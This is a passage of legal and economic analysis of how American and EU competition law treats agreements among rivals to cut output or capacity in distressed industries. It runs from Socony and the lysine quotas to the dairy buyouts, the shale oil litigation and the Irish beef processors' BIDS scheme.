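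In *Socony*, the Court refused to make an exception for the oil industry, whatever its peculiarities. Douglas wrote that Congress had not allowed "the age-old cry of ruinous competition" as a defence to price-fixing. If courts considered that defence, they would have to decide in every case whether the agreed price was reasonable. A reasonable price might also become unreasonable as conditions changed, and no public body would adjust it. If distressed industries deserved different treatment, Congress would have to provide it.

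This reasoning fits a continuing price agreement better than a single closure. If two firms pay a third to scrap its plant, a court doesn't have to keep checking the price, though nobody can quickly undo the closure if it proves to be a mistake. *Socony* did not settle the point, because the majors closed no refineries and the Court found no substantial evidence that they had induced the independents to make less gasoline. Still, Douglas described any combination that "tampers with price structures" as unlawful, which would cover a joint closure meant to lift prices.

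The companies also pointed to the government's involvement, for which they had a fair amount of evidence. In July 1934 the Secretary of the Interior, who administered the oil code, asked Arnott to help end price wars. Federal officials discussed the buying programmes with Arnott in March 1935. The companies offered to prove that in May the same officials asked him to do for Pennsylvania's refiners what had worked in the Mid-Continent. But in April the Secretary had warned Arnott in writing that lasting understandings between companies needed formal approval under the Recovery Act, which he offered to consider. The companies never obtained it.

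The U.S. Supreme Court held that the programmes would not have been immune even if officials had known of them and "winked at them", because Congress had laid down one procedure for gaining immunity. If informal encouragement were also enough, unauthorised officials and businessmen would be setting national policy. Even formal approval would have lapsed with the Act in June 1935, and the buying went on well into 1936.

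This may seem hard on companies that had done roughly what the government wanted. But when Congress had lifted the ban, it had usually required a public body to examine and approve the arrangement. In 1937, for example, it gave a federal commission power to fix minimum and maximum coal prices. The advice to go to Congress was therefore realistic, at least for an industry as large as coal.

### Footnote 59

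The most far-reaching part of the opinion is footnote 59, under which a conspiracy to fix prices breaks the law even if the conspirators have no power to move the market, take no further step and affect only a small amount of trade. The agreement itself is the crime, and all such agreements are illegal because of their actual or potential threat to the "central nervous system of the economy". Market power matters only when the charge is monopolisation, a separate offence under Section 2 of the Sherman Act.

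The footnote goes further than the main text, which describes combinations that have both the purpose and the effect of moving prices. The Court did not need to go that far, because the jury had found that prices rose. Prosecutors had to prove a rise in the Midwest only because the Wisconsin court's jurisdiction depended on sales there at the higher prices. Under the footnote, distressed firms that agree to prop up prices commit a crime as soon as they agree, even if the plan fails or their market share is too small for it to work.

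### What is left of the coal decision

*Socony* did not overrule *Appalachian Coals*. Douglas wrote that the two cases had only one essential feature in common, the presence of so-called injurious practices. The oil companies had set out to raise prices and had done so. In his account, the coal plan was not designed to fix prices in the consuming market, and any effect on them would be incidental and was still conjectural. He added that the plan would be illegal per se if it did involve price-fixing.

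This is not very convincing. Appalachian Coals would have set the price for all 137 producers, whereas each oil company went on setting its own. Parker, who had heard the evidence, found that control over prices was "the very crux of the plan". Justice Owen Roberts made a similar comparison in dissent. Both schemes were meant to put a floor under a market by dealing with distress sales, and he thought the 1933 decision should have controlled the result. Roberts and Justice Harlan Stone had both been in the 1933 majority, but Stone now sided with Douglas. Chief Justice Hughes, who had written the coal opinion, took no part in the oil case, and the other five members of that majority had left the Court. Justice James McReynolds, the lone dissenter in 1933, joined Roberts.

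The government challenged the coal plan before anyone could observe its effects, while the jury in the oil case had heard months of evidence about prices. That difference matters little under a per se rule, which exists so that courts do not have to wait for effects. The coal producers won in 1933 partly because they lacked the power to fix market prices, but footnote 59 makes lack of power irrelevant. It is hard to see how they could have won with the same plan in 1941.

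Many readers have therefore treated *Appalachian Coals* as a product of its time. Judge Diane Wood read it as an exception to the per se rule for distressed industries, and Judges Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook thought the Depression had shaken the Court's faith in competition. *How and Why the Per Se Rule Against Price-Fixing Went Wrong* reports that most scholars believe the Court dropped the per se rule in 1933 and restored it in 1940. If they are right, *Socony* effectively ended the exception. The label "Depression exception" is slightly misleading, since most of the surplus in coal dated from the First World War.

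*How and Why the Per Se Rule Against Price-Fixing Went Wrong* argues instead that the Court applied the same rule to price-fixing in 1933, in 1940 and in *BMI*, a 1979 case about the joint licensing of music, and that readers have missed this by ignoring the economic implications of the facts the trial court found. On this kind of reading, *Appalachian Coals* was a lawful joint selling agency whose common price was part of a wider service. The agency was to inspect and advertise the coal, research better ways to burn it and check buyers' credit. A single seller would also end pyramiding.

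This reading works better as law because it leaves *Socony* intact, but it fits the facts less well. Producers could have shared inspection, research and advertising without setting a common price, and they could have stopped pyramiding by agreeing to use only one agent each. The company would also have done little of the actual selling. It was to receive a 10% commission, pay 8% to subagents and keep 2%, and each producer could choose the subagents who sold its own coal. The company itself would have provided some useful services and controlled the price.

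Competitors today can safely rely on *Appalachian Coals* only to argue that a genuine joint sales operation may deserve review under the rule of reason. The decision offers little support to firms that agree only to sell less, however badly their industry is doing.

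## The American rule today on agreed limits to output and capacity

In *Socony*, the Supreme Court condemned agreements meant to move prices. Firms in an industry with too much capacity may prefer to agree on how much each will produce, or which plants will close, without mentioning price. American courts generally treat agreements on output like agreements on price. They have ruled less often on rivals who agreed only to close plants.

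### Why a quota counts as a price

The leading authority on agreed limits on quantity is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, had limited football broadcasts since 1951 because it feared that fans would stay at home instead of attending games. Its plan for 1982 to 1985 capped the number of televised games, and no college could appear more than six times in two years. When a group of leading football colleges signed a contract with another network for more appearances, the NCAA threatened to punish them in other sports as well.

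The Court held by seven votes to two that the NCAA's television plan was unlawful. It said that agreements to limit output, like price-fixing agreements, are ordinarily illegal per se. It judged this plan under the rule of reason because sports leagues are unusual, but the plan failed that test too. The trial judge had found that many more games would have been televised if colleges had been free to sell their own rights, and that the cap on televised games raised the price the networks paid. The NCAA replied that it had no market power. The Court disagreed, and added that a naked limit on price or output needs a justification even without proof of market power.

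Later that year, Circuit Judge Posner (1984), in *General Leaseways, Inc. v. National Truck Leasing Association*, explained why price and quantity agreements have the same effect. If sellers agree to charge more, some buyers drop out and the sellers supply less. If they agree to supply less, the price rises until demand has fallen to match. In the earlier example of four firms in a market where the price is 100 − Q, an agreement to charge 40 and an agreement to sell 60 units both result in 60 units sold at a price of 40. Posner also included agreements to divide territories, since a firm that is alone in its territory will cut output even without an agreement to do so.

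A quota and a fixed price are less alike when demand shifts. The price can fall in a slump under a quota, so buyers might then prefer a quota to a fixed price, though they would still pay more than under competition.

Makers of lysine, an amino acid that farmers feed to pigs and chickens, found that they needed both kinds of agreement. Circuit Judge Kanne (2000) recounted the history in *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson*, an appeal by two convicted executives of the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM). Three Japanese and Korean companies had once made all the world's lysine, and their cartel had at times raised the price to $3 a pound. In 1991 ADM opened a plant designed to produce two or three times as much as any other. Another Korean company entered at about the same time, and the price eventually fell to about 70 cents.

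In June 1992 ADM and two of its rivals agreed to raise prices, and the price soon reached $1.05. But they could not agree on how much each would sell, so each had a reason to undercut the others, and by the spring of 1993 the price was falling again. That October, ADM's vice chairman, Michael Andreas, threatened to flood the market unless the others accepted a division of sales. The companies settled on quotas for 1994 totaling the entire expected market of 245,000 tons, with 84,000 for Ajinomoto, the Japanese leader, and 67,000 for ADM. Each would report its sales every month. At the end of the year, any company that had exceeded its quota would buy the difference from those that had sold less than theirs.

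The purchases removed the reason to cheat. In a hypothetical example, two firms each have a quota of 100 million pounds, the agreed price is $1.20 and a pound costs 70 cents to make, so each firm earns $50 million. If one firm cuts its price to $1.19, it sells 130 million pounds and its rival sells 70 million. Without the purchase rule, the firm that cut its price earns $63.7 million. Under the rule, it must buy 30 million pounds from its rival at $1.20, so it produces only 100 million pounds itself and earns $48.7 million, less than if it had kept to the agreement.

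The executives argued that no court had ever held a "sales volume allocation" illegal per se. Kanne answered that the scheme was essentially an agreement to limit output and so raise prices. The quotas allowed for growth, but this did not help the defendants, because a fixed tonnage plus a fixed share of market growth is still a limit. By this reasoning, rivals who agree to expand more slowly than they otherwise would are restricting output, even if each produces more every year.

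### Where the rule of reason comes in

The Supreme Court judged the NCAA's restraints under the rule of reason because no college can produce a football game alone. Teams have to agree on the size of the field, how much violence to allow and who may play. These rules restrain competition in some way, but without them there would be no college football to sell. The 1979 *BMI* decision had already made a similar allowance for music licensing, where a radio station could buy one licence covering thousands of songs, which no single composer could offer.

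Useful cooperation between competitors does not, however, exempt their other agreements from the per se rule. In *General Leaseways*, about 130 local truck-leasing firms belonged to an association whose members repaired each other's trucks when they broke down far from home. This let small firms compete with national chains such as Hertz. But the association also kept its members' franchises ten to twenty miles apart so that they would not compete for many of the same customers. Posner could see no reason why the firms had to stay out of each other's markets in order to repair each other's trucks, and on the evidence so far he found a per se violation. In football, there was at least a plausible link between the limit and the product, since spreading television income might have kept the teams more evenly matched.

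Companies in a distressed industry might pool their research or share a warehouse. If they also agreed to limit output, they would likewise have to explain why the collaboration required each of them to make less.

Courts usually weigh genuine standards under the rule of reason because, unlike a tonnage limit, a standard lets any company that meets it sell as much as it likes. A rule that lysine must reach a certain purity still restrains its makers, and the cost of meeting it may drive some of them out of the market. The distinction is less clear when a standard also reduces capacity, as when egg producers agreed to give each hen more room.

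It may also be unclear whether an agreement restricts output at all. The per se rule covers practices that on their face would "always or almost always" reduce competition and output, but some joint arrangements increase output. If two firms replaced two half-empty plants with one shared plant that made each unit more cheaply, they might well sell more than before. A court would have to examine costs and demand to find out. This doubt concerns the agreement's likely effect. Under *Socony*'s footnote 59, parties to a plain quota cannot escape liability by showing that it failed.

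The U.S. Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule to the NCAA's football plan because league sport needs agreed rules. It rejected the argument that the plan was needed to protect ticket sales. The trial judge had found no good evidence that television emptied the stadiums, and the justices added that the NCAA was assuming its product could not attract a crowd in the face of competition, which is not a defence under the Sherman Act. One passage in Kanne's opinion could mislead a struggling industry by suggesting that the plan escaped the per se rule because colleges feared losing too much ticket revenue to go on holding games.

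### Paying farmers to stop producing

The clearest modern American examples of agreed capacity cuts come from farming. In the early 2000s, dairy farmers faced a milk surplus, volatile prices and shrinking federal support. In 2003 the National Milk Producers Federation set up Cooperatives Working Together, a programme to buy up cows. *Market Power in the U.S. Dairy Industry* (Bolotova, 2022) describes how it worked. Farmers who produced about 70% of the country's milk paid a levy of 5 cents per hundred pounds, rising to 10 cents in 2006. In each of ten rounds between 2003 and 2010, farmers bid the sum they would accept to slaughter their entire milking herd. The programme chose the best bids, audited the farms and gave the owners 15 days to send the cows to slaughter.

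An auction avoids some of the bargaining over who should close that held up the British steel foundries, because the farmers willing to leave for the least money identify themselves. But some of those farmers were probably about to leave anyway.

According to a complaint by buyers of butter and cheese, the programme retired 2,802 herds with 506,921 cows. That is between 5% and 6% of the average national herd in those years. The buyers estimated that it raised the price of milk by 5 cents per hundred pounds in 2003 and by 62 cents in 2007. If they were right, a farmer who paid the 10-cent levy in 2007 got back six times as much, and buyers of raw milk paid about $1.1 billion more that year. Farmers outside the programme got the higher price without paying the levy and were free to add cows.

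The national averages in Bolotova's study give a less dramatic picture:

| | 1995–2002 | 2003–2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy cows (millions) | 9.25 | 9.13 | −1.3% |
| Milk per cow (pounds a year) | 17,453 | 19,934 | +14.2% |
| Total milk (billion pounds a year) | 161.0 | 182.2 | +13.2% |
| Price to farmers (per hundred pounds) | $13.79 | $15.47 | +12.2% |

The herd hardly shrank, and total output rose because each cow gave more milk. Bolotova concludes that the programme slowed the growth of output and may have contributed to higher prices. The averages cannot show the size of either effect. Milk prices rose further after the buyouts ended, averaging $20.75 from 2011 to 2014, so other factors must have affected them.

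Retail buyers sued in 2011, and several large cooperatives settled with them for $52 million in 2016. Direct buyers of butter and cheese reached a $220 million settlement in 2019. The cooperatives admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlements left open whether the herd buyouts were legal.

In the early 2000s the Eastern Mushroom Marketing Cooperative, based in Pennsylvania, bought several mushroom farms and resold them with deeds that barred anyone from growing mushrooms there. British shipbuilders had used the same device seventy years earlier. It keeps newcomers from entering the industry the easiest way, by buying an old site and restarting production. The Department of Justice sued in 2004, and the cooperative agreed to remove the restrictions from the deeds. A deed restriction is easier to reverse than the slaughter of a herd, although lifting it does not make anyone reopen the farm.

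### The limits of the farm exemption

Both groups thought the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 protected them. The act lets farmers join together to process, handle and market what they grow. This includes setting their cooperative's prices, as the court noted in *Winn Dixie v. Eastern Mushroom* (2022), citing a 1960 Supreme Court decision.

The exemption depends partly on who belongs to the cooperative. In *In re Mushroom Direct Purchaser Antitrust Litigation*, Judge O'Neill (2009) decided this question before the rest of the buyers' claims and ruled against the cooperative because one member did not grow mushrooms. Buyers made a similar argument about the dairy cooperatives, according to *Cooperative production limits a 4 course antitrust meal*, an article by the American law firm Robins Kaplan. Defendants can still win without the exemption. When the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie took the mushroom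 growers to trial, the court applied the rule of reason and the jury found for the growers. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2023.

The act may not cover limits on production, even when every member is a farmer, because it mentions processing, handling and marketing but not growing. Bolotova therefore thinks courts will probably protect limits adopted after the harvest, such as holding back part of a crop from sale, and will not protect limits on planting or herd size.

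An agreement to limit output keeps prices high for longer than an agreement on price alone. Farmers can reasonably cite Posner's economics to argue that the two have the same effect, so it seems odd to allow one and forbid the other. But farmers who fix a high price and remain free to plant will plant more, and the surplus will push the price back down. A federal judge in Idaho reasoned along these lines in a 2011 case about potatoes. On this view, Congress could safely let farmers fix prices because they could not stop each other from growing more, a safeguard that an agreement to kill cows or close farms removes.

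No higher court has settled whether an agreement simply to close capacity is illegal per se, and the dairy and mushroom litigation produced no appellate ruling that it is. Relying on this gap would be rash, because Kanne judged the lysine quotas by their effect on output rather than by their name.

### Chicken, shale oil and the missing agreement

Dairy farmers and mushroom growers organised their cuts openly. In most other industries, the parties dispute whether there was an agreement at all, and the industry's distress can help the defendants argue that there was none.

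Buyers of broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, began suing the largest American producers in 2016. They alleged that the companies had cut their breeding flocks together in 2008 and 2009, and again in 2011 and 2012, and had monitored each other through detailed reports from a data firm, Agri Stats. Fewer breeding hens mean fewer chickens months later, so cutting the flocks is closer to a cut in capacity than to a cut in sales. The companies answered that each had its own reasons for the cuts. Feed had become very expensive, and a firm that loses money on every bird has reason to raise fewer even without an agreement. One of the biggest producers, Pilgrim's Pride, filed for bankruptcy in December 2008.

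Tyson, another of the biggest producers, agreed to pay $221.5 million to settle class claims. Sanderson Farms went to trial, and in October 2023 a Chicago jury found in its favour. Turkey buyers have brought a similar suit. They claim that the coordinated cuts were illegal per se and that the sharing of data was a separate offence under the rule of reason.

The largest current case of this kind concerns shale oil, which companies extract by fracturing rock. In suits that began in 2024, consumers, businesses and local governments accuse eight American producers, including Pioneer, Diamondback and Occidental, of agreeing to hold back production after years of rapid growth. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* lists five actions in two districts and eleven more that might be related. One court in New Mexico now handles the litigation.

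On August 31, 2026, Judge Matthew Garcia let most of the consumers' shale oil case proceed. Of the 54 claims, 49 survived in whole or in part, according to *In re Shale Oil Antitrust Litigation*, a page by Berger Montague, one of the law firms leading the case for the consumers. The judge dismissed the Sherman Act claim against one company, Expand Energy. He has yet to decide whether the court has jurisdiction over Pioneer, Hess and Hess's chief executive, according to PYMNTS's *US Shale Producers Must Face Oil Price-Fixing Claims, Judge Rules* (2026). The consumers want an injunction under federal law and damages under state laws, because federal antitrust law generally reserves damages for those who bought directly from the companies.

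The plaintiffs had to show that an agreement was plausible, which takes more than rivals behaving alike. MLex's *Shale oil companies fail to dismiss US price-fixing case* (2026) quotes the judge's list of factors that made an agreement plausible, which includes market structure, communications between the companies, odd output decisions and common ownership (the same investors holding shares in several rivals). Mealey's *Plaintiffs Say Defendants' Citation To Supplemental Authority In Shale Case Fails* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs have also pointed to Federal Trade Commission investigations, which they say uncovered collusive communications.

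The judge described the parallel conduct as "reduced relative output", so the charge does not depend on every company pumping less oil than before. PYMNTS's *US Shale Producers Lose Bid to Toss Oil Price Antitrust Case* (2026) reports the producers' objection that some of them had expanded during the alleged conspiracy. After the lysine case, such expansion is a weak defence if an agreement is proven, but it is fair evidence that no agreement existed. Investors who had lost money in the shale boom also had good reason to demand restraint from each company separately. The ruling does not decide whether the producers agreed or whether anyone paid more as a result.

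An earlier suit by oil consumers failed. They alleged that American oil companies' complaints about low prices in 2020 had led the Trump administration to press foreign governments to cut production. An appeals court held in 2024 that judges should not second-guess foreign policy. It also called the pandemic's effect on demand an "obvious alternative explanation" for the companies' own cuts, according to Insurance Journal's *Big Oil Companies Defeat Consumer Lawsuit Over Production, Prices* (2024). Garcia refused to dismiss the shale claims on foreign-policy grounds because they center on an agreement among American companies.

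A slump can therefore help a company show that it cut production on its own, but it can also give companies a motive to agree on cuts.

### The failing-firm defence is about mergers

American antitrust law has no defence for distressed industries. In the lysine case, Judge Kanne accepted that demand might be too low for five companies to run at full production and sell at a profitable price. He wrote that this was true of many markets, and held that oversupply did not excuse breaking the law.

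Merger law does have a failing-firm defence, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1930. It allows a company to buy a competitor that would disappear anyway, even if the merger would otherwise be unlawful. The parties must generally show that the failing firm will be unable to pay its debts in the near future, could not reorganise successfully in bankruptcy, and has tried in good faith to find a buyer who would pose less danger to competition.

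These conditions concern one firm, and an industry-wide slump does not satisfy them, because a company may lose money along with all its rivals and still be able to pay its debts for years. Enforcers accept such a merger mainly because it can preserve capacity that would otherwise leave the market, whereas a crisis cartel exists to remove capacity.

Two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, tried to use the defence for an agreement between competitors. In 1940, when one of them was losing money, they set up a joint company that fixed their subscription and advertising rates and pooled their profits, while their newsrooms stayed separate. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1969. The papers had not shown that the weaker one was about to close when it made the agreement, or that its owners had tried to sell it to anyone else. Justice Douglas wrote the opinion, as he had in *Socony*, where he told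 the oil companies that exceptions were a matter for Congress. The newspaper industry went to Congress, which passed the Newspaper Preservation Act in 1970.

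## Why the Court of Justice condemned the Irish beef processors' capacity cut

American appeals courts have not settled whether rivals may simply agree to close plants. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered such an agreement among Irish beef processors in 2008. It ruled against the processors even though they had not fixed a price or a production quota, a study that the government helped to commission had recommended the plan, and they had shown the plan to the Irish Competition Authority before carrying it out.

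### A plan for fewer slaughterhouses

Ireland had more beef-processing plants than its cattle could fill. In *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak*, Trstenjak (2008), who advised the Court of Justice independently before the judges decided, traced the surplus mainly to two causes. First, plants had been built and upgraded with heavy support, regardless of the demand for beef. Second, processors had built plants for a seasonal peak, when farmers sent much of their cattle to slaughter. Farmers later spread the cattle more evenly over the year, which left around 32% overcapacity even in the busiest weeks.

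The Irish government and the industry commissioned a study from the consultancy McKinsey, which reported in 1998. McKinsey expected processors with half-empty plants to compete harder, which would lower prices and profits and eventually drive some firms out of the market. It recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with the "stayers" compensating the "goers". It estimated that this would save the industry 18 million Irish pounds. A task force appointed by the agriculture minister backed the idea in 1999.

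In May 2002 the ten main processors, which produced about 93% of the beef sold in Ireland, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS). They aimed to remove 25% of the industry's capacity within a year, enough to process about 420,000 cattle annually. The Court of Justice later put this at almost three quarters of the surplus, which makes sense if the 32% surplus is a share of total capacity. On that reading, for every 100 cattle the plants could handle in a busy week, they were getting 68. Cutting that capacity to 75 would leave them about 91% full.

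Each goer would negotiate a payment, which BIDS would finance with loans from the stayers. In return, the goer had to:

- put its plants out of use;
- sell its equipment only outside the island of Ireland, or to stayers as spare parts or back-up;
- keep the land out of beef processing for five years;
- stay out of beef processing anywhere on the island for two years.

A company with several plants had to leave the industry altogether, rather than close its worst plant and keep running the others. Barry Brothers, a processor in County Cork, signed an exit agreement in September 2002.

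### How the levy discouraged growth

The stayers would get their loans back through a levy they paid on every animal they slaughtered. Each company would pay €2 a head up to its usual share of the kill and €11 a head above it. BIDS measured that share over the three years before the scheme. The levy would end once the loans were repaid.

Suppose a processor earns €10 on each extra animal before the levy, after paying for the animal and the variable cost of processing it. Up to its usual volume, the levy is €2 an animal, so it keeps €8. Above that volume, the levy is €11, so it loses €1 on each animal and will leave a production line idle even when there are cattle to fill it.

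Even with bigger margins, the levy distorts who gets the business. For example, company A has reached its usual volume and company B is 10,000 animals short of its own. Both can process an animal for €100, and they compete for an order that needs 10,000 cattle. The levy brings A's cost to €111 and B's to €102. A can match B only if it can process an animal for €91, so B could be almost 10% less efficient than A and still win the order. Trstenjak relied on this €9 gap.

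BIDS answered that the €11 was the price of taking over the goers' customers, and that every stayer would pay it. This reasonably describes a market in which all the stayers are growing. That may have been the usual case, since they had a quarter of the industry's capacity to replace. But stayers also compete for each other's existing customers. A company that lost some of them would drop below its usual share, and the levy would then help it win them back.

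Even if every stayer were growing, the levy might have affected prices. A stayer that expanded from 90,000 to 120,000 cattle would pay €180,000 on the first 90,000 and €330,000 on the rest. That averages €4.25 a head, but the levy on the next animal would be €11, which is the figure that matters when a company decides whether to produce more. The Competition Authority's 2011 notice explained that a levy tied to output raises marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), so it can reduce output and raise prices. The benefits of the scheme, by contrast, came largely from spreading fixed costs over more cattle. In the earlier example of four firms, savings in fixed costs did not reach customers.

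### From Dublin to Luxembourg

The Competition Authority told BIDS in June 2003 that the arrangements were unlawful, and sued at the end of that month. In the first ruling, the High Court of Ireland's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2006), Judge William McKechnie accepted that the surplus was real and structural. He found that the Authority had failed to prove that the scheme restricted competition by object or by effect.

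McKechnie reasoned that the processors had not fixed prices or shared out customers. Closing a quarter of the plants would do harm only if it caused a shortage, which was unlikely because the volume of Irish beef was expected to decline. The levy would raise costs, but fuller plants would lower them, and the processors' customers were strong enough to resist a price rise. Building a new plant was not profitable, but a new entrant could still buy one from a processor staying in the industry or from one outside BIDS. Imports already supplied a quarter of domestic consumption.

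He also thought that BIDS would have failed under the exception in Article 101(3), because it had not shown that consumers would receive a fair share of the benefit. This did not affect the result, since he had found no breach of Article 101(1).

The Competition Authority appealed, and in March 2007 the Irish Supreme Court referred to the Court of Justice the question of whether an arrangement like this restricted competition by object. The Supreme Court described the facts in terms fairly generous to the processors. It accepted that there was overcapacity, that this would seriously damage profits in the medium term, and that consultants thought the market was unlikely to remove it soon. It also accepted that the processors that stayed in the industry would remain free to set their own prices and output and to add capacity. The Court of Justice's ruling therefore did not depend on any doubt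 about the crisis.

### Why the crisis was no answer under Article 101(1)

In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd*, decided on 20 November 2008, the Court of Justice held that the scheme was a restriction by object. The Court was willing to suppose that the processors wanted only to remedy a crisis, not to restrict competition. It held that this was irrelevant under Article 101(1), because an agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also has a legitimate one. Such considerations count only under Article 101(3).

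The judges inferred the scheme's object from its design, which encouraged some competitors to withdraw so that the rest would be more profitable. Without the scheme, the processors could have improved their profits only by competing harder or merging. The scheme let them avoid both and share much of the cost of concentrating the industry. The judges found that this conflicted "patently" with the principle that each company must decide independently how to act on the market.

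The Court also found that specific terms of the agreement restricted competition. The €11 levy would deter some stayers from exceeding their usual volume. The limits on land and equipment were meant to keep newcomers out, since taking over an old plant cost much less than building a new one. The time limits on these restrictions did not change their object, though they might matter under Article 101(3).

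One of BIDS's replies was that the treaty's ban on limiting production refers to the market's total output, which would stay the same because the processors that stayed could process all the cattle. The Court of Justice answered only that the treaty's list of banned agreements is not exhaustive. Advocate General Trstenjak answered more fully, using the example of a market with two suppliers that both have a lot of idle plant. If one agrees with the other to shut down, total output need not fall, but the survivor now has a monopoly.

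BIDS also argued that prices would not rise. Trstenjak replied that firms in a market with overcapacity and steady output typically compete by cutting prices to fill their plants. A stable price after the scheme could therefore still be higher than the price without it. The McKinsey report supports this, because it had predicted that the surplus would push prices down, which would have made beef cheaper for the processors' customers, at least for a while.

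The processors' best argument was probably that they had little market power. Up to 90% of demand came from outside Ireland, and four large retailers dominated sales within it. The judges recorded this argument but never addressed it directly. If it was right, the scheme might have done buyers little harm. But lack of effect is a weak defence to a restriction by object, and Trstenjak would have considered the buyers' bargaining power only under Article 101(3). The argument also doesn't cover farmers, who would have had fewer processors to sell their cattle to, although McKechnie had considered the cattle market too and found no proven harm there.

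BIDS pointed out that earlier rulings against output limits had involved cartels that also fixed prices or production, and that the Commission had exempted capacity cuts in synthetic fibres and Dutch bricks. The exemptions did little to help BIDS at this stage, because an agreement needs an exemption only if it falls within Article 101(1).

Government support did not help the processors' case either. The state had paid for the study and a ministerial task force had urged the industry to act on it, but Trstenjak found that this did not amount to compulsion. The American oil companies had failed with a similar argument in *Socony*.

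Trstenjak also wrote that competition generally leaves the processors that are most efficient or serve their customers best, and that the scheme would replace this selection with a deal among the processors. This part of her opinion is more doubtful, because the evidence from British steel castings and American chemicals gives less reason to expect that the least efficient plants will close. But the BIDS scheme was not designed to choose any better, since a company with one good plant and one bad one could be paid to leave only if it closed both.

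On the day of the judgment, the European Commission (2008) welcomed it as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions. That reading goes somewhat further than the judgment, which covers agreements "with features such as those" of the BIDS contract. The judges did not say how they would have treated an agreement only to close plants, with no levy on growth and no limits on resale.

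### The exemption that no court decided

The case then went back to Ireland, where by November 2009 both sides accepted that the only remaining issue was whether the scheme met the four conditions of Article 101(3). In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2009), the Supreme Court of Ireland sent this question back to the High Court for a fuller analysis.

Two of the judges wrote opinions. Judge Kearns thought the scheme was far removed from more objectionable cartels and noted that BIDS had been open with the Competition Authority throughout. He thought that BIDS would not have to prove the exact size of the benefit if consumers would receive a fair share of it, and that a court could regard the restrictive covenants as indispensable if reducing capacity was a valid objective. Judge Fennelly agreed to send the case back, but wanted the High Court to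 start afresh in light of the Luxembourg ruling.

The disagreement over what "indispensable" refers to could have decided the case. A rule that keeps old plants out of newcomers' hands may well be indispensable to reducing capacity, since without it someone could buy a plant and reopen it. It is much less clear that the rule is indispensable to producing beef more cheaply, because a newcomer would reopen a plant only if it expected to make money there, and it might well run the plant better than the previous owner. Fennelly took the stricter view that a restriction must be indispensable to the objectives in Article 101(3) itself. The Competition Authority quoted him on this in its notice and left out Kearns's more lenient view.

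In 2010 the European Commission submitted written observations to the High Court. According to the CCPC's *Beef Industry Development Society Investigation* (2011), a case summary on the website of the Competition Authority's successor, this was only the fourth time the Commission had intervened in a national court this way. It intervened in this case because, in the downturn after 2008, companies in various industries were defending restrictive agreements by pointing to overcapacity or crisis, and there were few precedents under its 2004 guidelines.

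In January 2011, before the High Court had ruled, BIDS withdrew its claim for an exemption and agreed to pay a substantial part of the Competition Authority's costs. The agreement remained prohibited, but no court had decided whether the Commission was right about Article 101(3) or whether a better-designed scheme could have qualified for an exemption.

The Competition Authority published its notice that June. It is guidance from the winning party, and the CCPC's *BIDS Investigation* (2011) makes clear that the courts decide what the law is. Still, the notice sets out in detail what the processors would have had to prove:

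- **Efficiency gains.** The companies must calculate the savings and explain how they will arise. To do this they need to know which plants will close, which will expand and what each one's costs are. A scheme that pays whoever volunteers to leave cannot easily supply these figures in advance.
- **Benefit to consumers.** BIDS would have had to show that savings made largely in fixed costs would still reach its customers, despite the levy.
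- **Indispensability.** The companies must justify each restriction as well as the scheme as a whole. Besides mergers, the alternatives they have to consider include specialisation agreements, in which firms divide up products between them.
- **Remaining competition.** An agreement is unlikely to pass if its members have a large share of the market and it prevents entry or expansion. BIDS's members had about 93%.

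The last of these looks like the hardest for any crisis cartel to meet. A scheme needs most of the industry to join, or outsiders will get the higher price without paying for it. But less competition remains as more of the industry joins.

Delay was also a problem. An agreement has to meet the four conditions when the companies carry it out, not when they sign it, and the processors had put theirs on hold while the case was in court. By 2011 they would have needed new evidence, because McKinsey had studied the industry thirteen years earlier. Winning the case would have helped them little if the surplus had changed by then.

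Wardhaugh (2022), in *Enforcement of Competition Law in Times of Crisis*, blames the outcome partly on the Competition Authority, which in his view did not engage with the processors. He contrasts this with a later Dutch case about chicken welfare, in which the Dutch authority's explanation of what was wrong helped the companies find another solution. But BIDS notified the Competition Authority within days of being set up, sent three sets of submissions and gave an oral presentation, all before June 2003. It seems to have lacked advice on what would be acceptable. Such advice might not have saved the scheme, given how much of the market its members controlled, and Wardhaugh accepts that neither authority showed the companies how to bring their original plan within the law.

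### *Cartes Bancaires* and the test since 2014

BIDS had argued that courts should interpret restriction by object narrowly. Advocate General Trstenjak rejected this argument in 2008, but the Court of Justice accepted it in *Cartes Bancaires* in 2014.

That case concerned the French bank card system. In 2002 the group that ran it adopted new fees, including one for member banks that issued many cards but did little to sign up shops to accept them. The group said it wanted to stop these banks from free-riding on the others. The Commission thought the fees protected the large banks from new rivals with cheaper cards, and the EU's General Court agreed that they restricted competition by object. The court compared them with the BIDS levy, since both made it expensive for some members to grow.

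The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in September 2014. It held that the category covers only coordination that reveals "a sufficient degree of harm" to competition to make proof of effects unnecessary. An agreement does not qualify merely because it could restrict competition. The General Court had explained how the fees might hinder some banks, but not why they were harmful enough by nature to qualify. The case went back to the General Court, which in 2016 upheld most of the Commission's decision on the basis of the fees' effects.

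The 2014 ruling makes some of the earlier language out of date. The Competition Authority's notice, for example, describes restrictions by object as those that by their nature have the potential to restrict competition. That description is now too broad, because many agreements have this potential.

In *Cartes Bancaires*, the Court distinguished BIDS rather than overruling it. The judges explained that the Irish scheme was meant to change the structure of the market appreciably by getting competitors to withdraw, and that nobody had shown the French fees were meant to do the same. They treated the Irish scheme as an example of the degree of harm that the French case lacked.

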